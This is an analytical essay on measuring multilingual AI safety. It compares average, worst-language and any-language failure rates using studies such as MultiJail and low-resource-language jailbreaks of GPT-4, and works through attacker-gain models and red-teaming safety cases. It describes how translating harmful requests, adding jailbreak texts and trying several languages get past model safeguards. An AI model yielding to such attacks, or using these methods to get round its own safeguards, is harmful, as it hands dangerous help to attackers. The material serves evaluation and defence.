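Shah and colleagues used fixed replies so that clumsy writing wouldn't distort the results, but poor comprehension still could. A model that understood nothing of a language would presumably pick the endorsement about half the time, and the rates for the five nearly absent languages lie between 35% and 57%. Part of the increase may therefore be guessing rather than a stronger tendency to agree, which would also explain why the topic made so little difference. Guessing can't easily explain rates above 70%,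 unless the endorsements were more predictable as text. The models are also small, and the study provides little evidence about what the largest commercial models would write in a real conversation.

Even so, the table shows that the choice between models can depend on how the results are summarized. Sarvam-M, whose tokenizer and training data were made for Indian languages, has the lowest average, but in the five nearly absent languages it is almost the worst and Llama 3.1 does best.

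### Maximin, priority and equal treatment

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, asked how to choose between models when neither is better in every language. They found that researchers usually chose the model with the higher unweighted average, without giving a reason. They proposed *maximin* instead, which selects the model whose lowest score in any language is highest. In one set of results for labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 with a minimum of 15.9, and MMTE averaged 72.3 with a minimum of 43.1. Maximin favours MMTE because its minimum is 27 points higher, although its average is 0.3 points lower.

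The principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. For languages, the question is which model someone would pick without knowing which language they would grow up speaking. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the average, because a person with an equal chance of being anyone has the best expected outcome when the average is highest. The thought experiment alone doesn't settle which standard to use, because the choice depends on how much weight to give the worst outcome.

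Choudhury and Deshpande have a second argument, which is mathematical. If a_j is a model's score in language j and w_j is the weight of that language, maximin solves

max over models of (min over weights of Σ w_j a_j)

The inner minimum puts all the weight on the model's worst language, as an adversary would. Maximin is therefore the cautious choice for someone who has no idea what the weights are or expects an opponent to set them. This argument is strong where an attacker picks the language but much weaker for accidental harm, because usage, though it shifts over time, won't all move to one language such as Kamba. Choudhury and Deshpande allow for restricting the weights to a plausible set. If that set is narrow, the cautious choice comes close to maximising an ordinary weighted average.

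They use "prioritarian" and "Rawlsian" almost interchangeably, but philosophers usually separate the two. On the priority view, associated with Derek Parfit, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but benefits to enough better-off people can still outweigh it. Suppose the value of cutting a failure rate by one point is proportional to the current rate. A cut in C, at 20%, then counts 20 times as much per speaker as a cut in A, at 1%. Since A has 90 times as many speakers, A still comes first. If the value is proportional to the square of the rate, a cut in C counts 400 times as much per speaker, and C comes first. The priority view gives weight to the Kamba speaker's complaint without ignoring everyone else, but the ranking depends on an exponent that someone has to choose.

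Another argument appeals to equal treatment. Customers who pay the same subscription can expect the same protection, and Lucas and colleagues point out that speakers of languages in some non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange, because models split those scripts into more tokens. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's errors across languages. Taken literally, this is a poor standard for safety, because a developer could meet it by letting the English failure rate rise to match the worst language, without making any language safer. A more sensible standard entitles every customer to the same minimum and allows a developer to exceed it in some languages.

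### An average plus a minimum

Lucas and colleagues propose something close to a fixed minimum in every supported language. They want "universal floors" for harms that every society condemns, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, while communities decide what else counts as harmful in their own language. In their view, a company that markets a system as multilingual makes a promise about how safety is distributed across languages. They recommend testing 20 to 25 languages with different amounts of training data and publishing the largest gap, but they set no numerical threshold for the floors.

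A minimum differs from maximin because it requires nothing more once every language has met it. Suppose a developer has twelve months of work to divide among languages A, B and C, where B has 90 million speakers and a 10% failure rate. Each month cuts the failure rate in A or B by a fifth of its current value, but in C by only a twentieth, because there is so little text to work with. The table shows the result of each rule, again for 50,000 self-harm conversations a month, divided in proportion to speakers.

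| Rule | Months on A, B, C | Failure rates in A, B, C | Unsafe answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 0, 0, 0 | 1%, 10%, 20% | 1,000 |
| Lowest average | 6, 6, 0 | 0.26%, 2.6%, 20% | 336 |
| Maximin | 0, 0, 12 | 1%, 10%, 10.8% | 954 |
| Lowest average, with no language above 15% | 3, 3, 6 | 0.51%, 5.1%, 14.7% | 534 |

Under maximin, the developer spends the whole year on C, which has 1% of the speakers, and the total number of unsafe answers barely changes. Maximin would require this even if a year of work lowered the rate in C only from 20% to 19.9%. With the minimum, the developer spends half the year on C and still prevents nearly half of all unsafe answers. But compared with the plan that gives the lowest average, speakers of C get about 26 fewer unsafe answers a month, while speakers of A and B get about 225 more. Anyone who defends a minimum has to accept some trade-off of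 this kind, and a stricter threshold makes it worse.

How much work a minimum in every language would take depends on whether safety training in one language carries over to others. Lucas and colleagues are pessimistic about safety training added after a model has learned its languages. They cite Shen and colleagues, who found that reward models, which score answers during such training, did no better than chance in low-resource languages (about 49% accuracy). But that result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in five languages, and Javanese wasn't one of them. After Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on 2,014 examples of safe answers, all in formal Indonesian, its unsafe answers in Javanese fell from 196 to 45 out of 500, and its scores on Indonesian knowledge tests barely changed. A minimum therefore looks practical for Javanese, but the same method may not work for Kamba, because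 Javanese is related to Indonesian and Sailor2 was built for Southeast Asian languages.

Azmi and colleagues didn't check whether the retrained model also refused more harmless questions. A minimum needs a limit on those refusals too, or a developer could get C below 15% by making the model refuse nearly everything in that language.

A minimum that applies only to supported languages also rewards a developer for supporting fewer of them. Lucas and colleagues say that when a model misses a threshold, its documentation should say so clearly. That is more honest than reporting only an average, but the model will usually still answer in the language, and the people who depend on it are unlikely to read the documentation. Blocking the language would prevent the unsafe answers, but people who speak no other language would also lose the good ones.

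## Average, worst language and any language compared on one dataset: MultiJail

How much a developer gives up by choosing an average over a minimum depends on how much failure rates differ between real languages, so examples with invented languages can't show it. MultiJail, a dataset from 2023, is a good real example because Deng and colleagues published enough results to calculate all four summaries for the same model.

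The pilot study for MultiJail used 15 harmful English requests that OpenAI had written to get past a model's safeguards and published in its GPT-4 technical report. The requests were machine-translated into 30 languages and sent to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo-0613). The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in the high-resource languages to 55% in the low-resource ones.

The full dataset adds 300 requests from a collection by Anthropic, in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of the web text in CommonCrawl; Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1%. With the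 English originals, the dataset contains 3,150 requests.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered each request once. Google Translate put the answers into English, and GPT-4 labeled them safe, unsafe or invalid. In the pilot, GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the pilot covered only 15 requests and only ChatGPT's answers, whereas in the main test GPT-4 also graded its own answers.

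Deng and colleagues ran every request in two scenarios. In the "unintentional" scenario, the model received only the translated request. In the "intentional" scenario, they added a popular English jailbreak text from a public website, because a malicious user would probably look one up. This was an early attempt to measure accidental harm and misuse separately. Since the requests are the same in both scenarios, any difference in the results comes from the jailbreak text.

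### GPT-4's answers to the plain requests

The table below combines GPT-4's results in the unintentional scenario with Ethnologue's 2026 figures for first- and second-language speakers. The counts of unsafe answers are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives each language's contribution to the speaker-weighted average.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Unsafe answers out of 315 | Failure rate | Contribution (percentage points) |
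|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,183 | 11 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| Standard Arabic | 335 | 11 | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| Bengali | 274 | 40 | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Vietnamese | 97 | 15 | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| Swahili | 95 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.16 |
| Korean | 82 | 12 | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| Thai | 71 | 16 | 5.1% | 0.10 |
| Javanese | 69 | 36 | 11.4% | 0.21 |
| Italian | 66 | 8 | 2.5% | 0.04 |

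Three of the four summaries can be calculated from these numbers. The any-language rate can't, but Deng and colleagues report it as 27.3%, or 86 of the 315 requests. That figure covers only the nine non-English languages, and including English, which had three failures, would add at most three requests.

| Summary | All ten languages | Nine languages, without English |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-weighted average | 3.4% | 5.1% |
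| Equal-weight average | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Worst-language rate (Bengali) | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Any-language rate | 27.3% to 28.3% | 27.3% |

The any-language rate is eight times the speaker-weighted average, and the average is the figure that depends most on choices outside the test. Counting only native speakers, rather than including second-language speakers, cuts English's share of the weight from 40% to less than 20% and raises the average to about 4.4%. (The exact value depends a little on how one counts native speakers of the Arabic dialects.) Smaller disagreements about population hardly matter. For example, Ethnologue gives Javanese 69 million speakers rather than the 83 million cited earlier, and using the higher figure adds only 0.03 percentage points.

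The size of the improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 also depends on the summary used. The worst-language rate fell by 55%, from 28.3% to 12.7%. The equal-weight average fell by 41%, from 9.2% to 5.5%, the any-language rate by 39%, from 44.8% to 27.3%, and the speaker-weighted average by 27%, from 4.7% to 3.4%. GPT-4 gave far fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT in Bengali and Thai, but a few more in English (3 instead of 2) and Mandarin (11 instead of 7), which together have 71% of the speakers. Those increases are small enough to be due to chance, but in the speaker-weighted average they offset part of the large improvement in other languages.

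### A weak language with 274 million speakers

The worst language in this test is Bengali, which has more speakers than Portuguese or Indonesian, so ignoring it would noticeably affect an average weighted by speakers. Deng and colleagues put its native speakers at 285 million, but they cite an encyclopedia article about the Bengali people. Ethnologue counts 234 million native speakers and 274 million speakers in total. Bengali is still a low-resource language. W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) found it on fewer than 0.1% of the websites whose language it could identify.

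Because Bengali has so many speakers, a developer would do similar work here to improve either the average or the worst case. Eliminating every failure in Bengali would lower the speaker-weighted average from 3.4% to 2.5%. Only Mandarin offers a larger reduction, 1.1 points, but achieving it would mean removing the last few failures from a language that is already fairly safe. A developer who cared only about the average should therefore have started on Bengali early. By contrast, even a complete fix for Kamba barely changes a speaker-weighted average.

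The agreement depends on how many people happen to speak Bengali, though. If Bengali had one million speakers and the same failure rate, the speaker-weighted average would be 2.7%, but the worst-language rate would still be 12.7%.

Bengali may not have been GPT-4's worst language. Javanese had only four fewer unsafe answers and many more invalid ones (42 against 13). Among valid answers, 13.2% were unsafe in each language. Which of the two ranks worst hardly affects the worst-language rate, but it matters a good deal to a developer deciding where to work first, because Bengali has four times as many speakers.

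The worst language also changes from model to model. Deng and colleagues ran the plain requests on three open models as well: Meta's Llama2-chat; Vicuna, which had no specific safety training; and SeaLLM-v2, built for Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Speaker-weighted average | Equal-weight average | Worst-language rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 2.2% | 2.6% | 7.3% (Arabic) |
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 12.7% (Bengali) |
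| ChatGPT | 4.7% | 9.2% | 28.3% (Bengali) |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 7.7% | 11.4% | 30.5% (Swahili) |
| Vicuna | 38.2% | 39.3% | 57.1% (English) |

Vicuna's highest failure rate was in English. In Chinese, where it gave even fewer invalid answers than in English, only 15.2% of its answers were unsafe. Deng and colleagues attribute its unpredictable results to the disorganised mix of languages in its training data. In Bengali, its failure rate was only 23.5% because three quarters of its answers were invalid; almost all the rest were unsafe. Llama2-chat ranks first in the table partly because it also gave many invalid answers, 22% over the nine non-English languages and 41% in Bengali. SeaLLM-v2 had low failure rates (between 3% and 6%) in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, the three languages in the test that it was built for, but did badly in Swahili and Bengali, which it wasn't built for. So a list of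 one model's weak languages is a poor guide to another's.

### Why trying several languages works

An attacker who sent every request in Bengali would have got 40 unsafe answers from GPT-4. One who tried all nine non-English languages would have got an unsafe answer to 86 requests, more than twice as many. The other eight languages add to the total only when they get an unsafe answer to a request that did not get one in Bengali.

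There were 169 unsafe answers across the nine languages. If the failures had overlapped completely, so that every request that failed anywhere also failed in Bengali, the any-language rate would equal the worst-language rate of 12.7%. If no two languages had failed on the same request, it would be 169/315, or 53.7%. Between these limits lies the value for independent failures, where knowing that a request failed in Thai would say nothing about whether it failed in Korean. With r_l as the failure rate in language l, that value is

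1 − Π(1 − r_l)

If unsafe answers were independent across languages, the product would be the chance that a request gets no unsafe answer in any of the nine languages. For GPT-4 the product is 57.2%, so the predicted any-language rate is 42.8%. Deng and colleagues also give the any-language rate for each group of three languages, which allows the same comparison within each group.

| Languages | Complete overlap | Measured | Independent failures | No overlap |
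|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.8% | 5.7% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 5.1% | 9.2% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 12.7% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 30.5% |
| All nine | 12.7% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 53.7% |

In the three high-resource languages, GPT-4 failed on nearly the same requests. It failed on 15 in Vietnamese, and Chinese and Italian added only 3 more. GPT-4 probably handled these requests badly in any language, perhaps because it didn't recognise them as harmful. In the three low-resource languages, it failed on 72 different requests, at least 48 of them in only one of the three. Many of these failures seem to come from how the model handled a particular request in a particular language.

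ChatGPT also failed unusually often on Bengali questions about weapons and Thai questions about substance abuse. Someone can exploit such differences without knowing about them in advance by trying each request in different languages.

The overlap makes it hard to estimate the any-language rate from a developer's table of rates by language. The usual shortcut of treating failures as independent would have overestimated GPT-4's any-language rate by more than half and ChatGPT's by about 40% (63.4% instead of the measured 44.8%). Using the worst-language rate would have underestimated GPT-4's any-language rate by more than half.

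The measured rate doesn't reveal what would happen with a tenth or a hundredth language either. Suppose that 32% of the requests are risky, that GPT-4 never fails on the others, and that failures among the risky ones are independent. This predicts an any-language rate of about 27%, close to the real one, and on this assumption no number of extra languages could raise it above 32%. But if every request has some small chance of failing in each new language, the rate keeps climbing towards 100%. Nine languages are too few to tell these possibilities apart. (The simple version with 32% also fits the high-resource group badly, where it predicts 9.7% instead of 5.7%.)

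Deng and colleagues report the 27.3% under the unintentional scenario, but someone who repeats a harmful request in nine languages until one works is doing so deliberately. They took the idea of counting any success from *Jailbroken* (2023), which simulated an attacker who could choose among 28 attacks for each request and counted a success if any of them worked. The 27.3% is therefore best read as a misuse figure for a person with a translation tool and no other tricks. Such a person could get 72 of the 86 successes with only the three low-resource languages. They also wouldn't need human translators, since ChatGPT's average failure rate was slightly higher with machine translations (11.2%) than with human ones (10.2%).

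### The same requests with a jailbreak text

With the English jailbreak text added, GPT-4's failure rates rose steeply in every language.

| Summary, GPT-4 | Plain requests | With jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Speaker-weighted average, ten languages | 3.4% | 35.2% |
| Equal-weight average, ten languages | 5.5% | 39.5% |
| Worst-language rate | 12.7% (Bengali) | 52.4% (Javanese) |
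| Any-language rate, nine languages | 27.3% | 79.05% |

The average that Deng and colleagues themselves report for this scenario is 40.7%, because they leave English out.

Relative differences between languages shrank when the jailbreak text was added. On plain requests, the average failure rate in the low-resource group was 2.8 times that in the high-resource group (10.2% against 3.6%). With the jailbreak text it was only 1.1 times as high (44.8% against 40.2%), and the medium-resource group had the lowest rate, 37.1%. ChatGPT's failure rate was lower in the low-resource group (79.4%) than in the high-resource group (81.9%). Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction mostly determines the model's response, so the language of the request matters less. In percentage points, however, the gaps between individual languages widened. GPT-4's rates ranged from 28% in English to 52%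 in Javanese.

The order of the languages also changed under jailbreaks. Bengali, the worst language on plain requests, had the sixth-highest rate of unsafe responses out of ten, below the average. Italian, the safest after English on plain requests, had the third-highest. A developer who tested jailbreaks only in the language that did worst on plain requests would have underestimated the worst rate by 14 points. A worst-case claim about misuse therefore requires testing every language with jailbreaks.

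The choice of language still helped the attacker considerably. With the jailbreak text, 28% of requests succeeded in English, while 79% succeeded in at least one of the nine other languages. Failures again overlapped heavily across languages, since independent failures at these rates would have let 99% of requests succeed in at least one language. GPT-4 withstood 66 of the 315 requests in all nine languages, and ChatGPT withstood two.

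Deng and colleagues also tried to reduce these failures with further training. They had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, a mix of harmful requests with explanations of why they were unacceptable and ordinary questions with helpful answers, and translate them into the nine languages. They then trained ChatGPT on all 500 examples. Its average failure rate fell by 61% on plain requests (from 10.2% to 4.0%) but only by 26% with the jailbreak text (from 80.9% to 60.0%). As they raised the share of safety examples in the training set from none to all, ChatGPT's accuracy on two standard tests of reasoning and language understanding fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. They suspected that accuracy fell because the training answers were mostly short refusals with only a brief reason.

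The two scenarios are easy to confuse, and the resulting error is large. In 2023, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.94% for plain requests and 83.49% with the jailbreak text. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent plain translations of a subset of the MultiJail requests to seven newer models, and only one model exceeded 10% in any language. They compare this result with the 83.49% and conclude that plain translation has become less effective, but most of the decline they describe comes from comparing different tests.

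### The other 79%

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported the best-known number in this field, which is that translation alone got harmful answers to 79% of requests. That figure counts a request if it got a harmful answer in any of four low-resource languages. The highest rate in a single language was 53%, in Zulu. The 79% is almost identical to GPT-4's any-language rate on MultiJail with the jailbreak text, but it comes from a different experiment.

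The other three were Scots Gaelic (43%), Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%). If failures in the four languages had been independent, the pooled rate would have been 84%, so they overlapped even less than in MultiJail's low-resource group. About two thirds of the answers in both Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified the language or translated the request instead of responding to it, so the lower rates for these languages don't reflect better safeguards.

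Yong and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 as Deng and colleagues, with 520 other requests and human graders. In five of the six languages that both studies tested, the failure rates differ by at most two percentage points. Bengali, for example, had rates of 13.3% and 12.7%. Thai is the exception, with 10.4% and 5.1%. The similarity suggests that the far higher rate in Zulu has more to do with the language than with the requests or the grading.

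The same model's worst-language rate was therefore 13% or 53%, depending on whether Zulu was tested. Including Zulu would have changed the speaker-weighted average much less. Zulu has fewer than 50 million speakers, so adding it to MultiJail's ten languages at a rate of 53% would have raised the average from 3.4% to at most 4.1%.

The label "low-resource" wouldn't have been a reliable way to find the gap either. Yong and colleagues, who used a different classification from Deng and colleagues, counted Bengali as a mid-resource language.

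None of these rates describes a model that people use today. OpenAI shut down the tested version of ChatGPT in September 2024 and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the tested version of GPT-4, according to its *Deprecations* page. GPT-5 is due to be shut down on OpenAI's developer platform on 11 December 2026. Newer models differ widely in the same language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested eight open models in Bengali with a different set of requests and found failure rates from 0.2% to 25.1%.

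## When the attacker chooses the language: a safety case against misuse

Failure rates like GPT-4's measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, but a claim about misuse has to be about damage, which also depends on how long attackers persist and how much the answers help them. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could estimate damage from test results, for an AI assistant that would help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They never mention languages, but several steps of their argument hold only if the safeguards and the people testing them can handle languages other than English.

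The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of one route to harm. It then pays red-teamers to try to defeat its safeguards and get answers to these requests, in any order and with any resource a novice could use, including the internet and other AI models. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards) and records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after a given time. A separate red team works out how much time account bans would add. Together, the results give E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

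An "uplift model" converts this time into damage. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D) and the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend (f(t)). Tests of the model without safeguards give the chance of success after time t, p_pre(t), and the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day, Q. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards slow attackers down without changing what they ask for, so

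p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The expected damage per year is then

R = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift is R minus the damage to expect if the assistant didn't exist. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below a threshold. It keeps red-teaming afterwards, and has one month to respond if the risk is heading over the threshold.

These formulas do not average over languages. Suppose that without safeguards, 60 requests over 30 days would give a novice a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes a day per request in English, reaching that 10% chance takes 90 days. If it takes a tenth of a day per request in another language, reaching it takes 36 days. If 5% of attackers would persist for 90 days and 40% for 36, eight times as many would reach a 10% chance using the second language. A red-teamer who finds such a language will use it for every request,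 so each red-teamer's curve reflects the best route that person found.

The developer then combines the curves of all the red-teamers, which can hide a language in which the safeguards are weak. If only one red-teamer in twenty thinks of trying Zulu, its weakness affects a twentieth of the estimate, although anyone could use Zulu once the weakness became known.

| Part of the argument | What it requires across languages |
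|---|---|
| The requests represent the route to harm | Experts haven't missed variants that depend on another country's suppliers or institutions |
| Red-teamers are more competent than novices | Some of them try other languages and can judge the answers |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | Classifiers and patches in the released product work as well in every language as they did in the test |
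| The uplift model doesn't underestimate risk | Results in English don't understate how much the assistant adds for anyone |
| Bans and identity checks slow attackers down | The system notices suspicious requests in every language |

The requirement on red-teamers is probably the hardest to meet. Clymer and colleagues recommend a diverse team so that it explores enough strategies, but a Hausa speaker will think of trying Hausa sooner than a team of English-speaking security contractors will. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needs a month to react has enough time. But the developer has to notice the collapse first, and it might not if it monitors mainly English.

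The row on the uplift model can fail because the assistant could add more for someone who can't read technical English than for an English speaker. Such a person may have a lower chance of success without the assistant, and this could outweigh the lower quality of its answers in other languages. English capability tests should overstate that quality, since a model is usually at its best in English.

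A developer could deal with all this at the start. The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) is to state what the safeguards must achieve and, preferably, which attackers and assumptions the developer has in mind. That statement should include the languages those attackers can use.

### Why choice points to the maximum

The argument for worst-case coverage is that the developer commits to its safeguards before the attacker looks for a gap. If L_l is the expected loss from an attack in language l and w_l is that language's share of speakers, attackers who use each language in proportion to its speakers cause an average loss of Σ w_l L_l. An attacker who knows the losses and wants to do as much damage as possible causes an expected loss of max L_l. Halving the failures in every language except the worst would cut the average but leave the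 loss from this attacker unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to cover more languages in adversarial tests than in ordinary ones follows the same reasoning.

Random faults, such as cracks from metal fatigue, occur regardless of how much damage they would do on a particular flight, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging fault to exploit. Weighting each fault by how often it occurs, as Zhao does for software, is therefore sound for accidents but not for attacks.

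Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of individual contributions. It can be the smallest contribution (weakest link), as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or the largest (best shot), as when one person's success is enough for everybody. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the idea to computer security and illustrated it with city walls. A wall of uneven height protects only as well as its lowest point, but if a city has several walls, only the highest one matters. Safety training that varies by language resembles the uneven wall, and a separate safeguard that works equally well in every language would be a second wall.

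Much of this literature is about free riding, where people shirk because others will do the work. That hardly applies to a single developer, but the costs do. Varian found that when people differ in how expensive effort is for them, adding more people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the person with the highest cost sets the level. Something similar holds for a developer that pays for every language itself. Let x be the level of protection in all languages, c_l the cost of one more unit in language l, P(x) the chance of preventing an attack and V the value of doing so. By adapting Varian's formula, the best level satisfies

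P′(x) = Σ c_l / V

Each additional unit of protection helps less than the last, so P′ falls as x rises. Adding a language raises the right-hand side but leaves V unchanged, so less protection is worth paying for. A developer that takes the worst case seriously therefore has a reason to support fewer languages or to find safeguards whose cost doesn't grow with the number of languages.

The maximum also doesn't have to be zero. In Varian's model of a contest between a defender and an attacker, the attacker gives up if its ratio of costs to benefits is high enough relative to the defender's. The defender then makes just enough effort to deter the attack. For languages, this would mean making an attack unprofitable in each one, even if some unsafe answers still get through.

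### What an attacker would maximise

An attacker wants useful help, and an unsafe answer can be useless. A rough measure of what a request in language l is worth is

compliance × uplift − cost

where compliance is the chance of getting an unsafe answer, uplift is counted per answer, and cost covers translation, checking and the risk of a ban. The table applies this to the three invented languages, with uplift and cost in hours of work saved or spent.

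| Language | Compliance | Uplift of an answer | Cost of a request | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 hours | 0 hours | 1 hour |
| B | 10% | 80 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| C | 20% | 30 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |

C has the most failures, but B is the most dangerous because the model writes it much better. Suppose the next version halves compliance in C to 10% but is also more fluent, so that an answer saves the attacker 70 hours. The expected gain in C then rises from 4 hours to 5, although a developer who published only failure rates would report that the problem had halved.

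The multiplication counts a half-useful answer as worth half as much as a fully useful one, which is often wrong. If a procedure has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60% of cases, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 11%. A modest loss of quality then greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success. But if the attacker can check each step before going on, errors mostly just delay the attacker.

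In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring compliance times uplift. They had experts write 1,235 adversarial tasks on topics such as weapons, terrorism and crime, in English and Korean versions, and tested 14 models on them. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer is scored on up to seven yes-or-no questions about specific harmful content, weighted by severity. The score doesn't subtract the attacker's costs or compare the answer with what a search engine would find.

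Average harm was about 10 points lower (out of 100) in Korean than in English. Refusals explain only part of this gap, because for 12 of the 14 models harm was also significantly lower among answers that weren't refusals. But red-teamers had refined many of the prompts in English against leading models before translators put them into Korean, whereas an attacker who chose Korean could refine prompts in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics and asked directly, the average difference in compliance shrank to about one point. The five open models now complied more often in Korean, by 6 points on average, while the closed models still complied less often. So the model and the style of attack can affect which of two languages is more dangerous.

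### Whether weak languages still give weak answers

If models reliably gave poor answers in the languages where they refuse least, a developer could leave those languages out of the worst case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that misuse risk is tolerable: the model lacks the dangerous capability, or safeguards keep people from using it. A developer might make the safeguards argument for English and the inability argument for Igbo.

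The second half of that argument had some support in 2023. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave relevant answers to 98% to 100% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, but only 82% in Armenian, 72% in Igbo and 65% in Kamba. Igbo had the highest share of harmful answers among the relevant ones, at 38%, or 27% of all requests in Igbo.

Irrelevant answers are weak protection, though. With a harmful answer 27% of the time, an attacker writing in Igbo would need 3.7 tries on average to get one, compared with 2.6 if every answer had been relevant. Shen and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which matters more than relevance.

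In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbroken models answer correctly. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology, then got round the refusals and marked the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, translating the request (into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili) cut accuracy on the hardest maths problems from 44.5% to below 27%. Across eight types of jailbreak, they found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how accurate the answers were, so how often a model complies is a poor measure of how much its answers would help an attacker.

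Much of this loss has disappeared in newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, most of which disguise the text rather than translate it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

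The same advice seems right for languages with a fair amount of text. *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives 2025 models' scores on a professionally translated knowledge test as a percentage of each model's score in English.

| Language | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
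| Swahili | 89.8% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 79.7% | 52.7% |

Bengali was GPT-4's worst language on MultiJail's plain requests, but by 2025 models worked well enough in Bengali that poor answer quality gave almost no protection against misuse. Poor quality in Yoruba gave some protection, mostly with the small model. The real performance gap in Yoruba is somewhat wider than it looks, because the test is multiple-choice and a model can score 25% by guessing.

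For languages with still less text, the evidence comes mainly from translation. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had over 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then compared the result with the original. Translation quality closely tracked a language's share of web text (a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale). It was much lower for low-resource languages, but the gap is narrowing with successive model releases.

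How much protection remains depends heavily on the model. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 79.4 on low-resource languages and 93.0 on high-resource ones. The runner-up, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4 on low-resource languages. An inability argument that holds for one of these models could fail for the other, and the next release could invalidate it.

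Tests can also understate what a model can do. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) is about how translation errors and evaluation details skew multilingual results. On one test that models solved almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.2%. Both models handle French very well, so a faulty test is the likelier explanation. Such faults matter more in a safety case than in an ordinary benchmark, because they could lead a developer to treat a language as harmless when the model is capable in it.

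### Switching languages or trying again

An attacker who gets a refusal in English can also just ask again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% failure rate in language A, an attacker needs 23 tries to match the 20% chance from a single try in C. If an answer in C is worth 30% as much as one in A, as in the invented example, about six tries in A have the same expected value as one in C (ignoring costs). On these numbers, the weak language saves the attacker some effort but doesn't provide anything they couldn't get in A.

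Real requests vary in how likely they are to succeed, which makes repetition less effective. If a 1% failure rate means that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, asking again achieves nothing. For a given average rate, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on what plain repetition can achieve. GPT-4 failed on about 1% of MultiJail's requests in English, so nine tries in English should have succeeded on at most about 8% of them. One try in each of nine other languages succeeded on 27%. Deng and colleagues didn't run the nine English tries, but on this estimate most of the 27% came from changing the language rather than from the number of attempts.

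Repeated requests also make an attacker easier to detect. Under the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe, an account that keeps making suspicious requests is suspended, then warned and banned. Trying nine languages carries much the same risk if the system recognises all nine attempts. Clymer and colleagues' safety case measures everything in time, so both strategies can be compared on one scale.

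### When the average still matters for misuse

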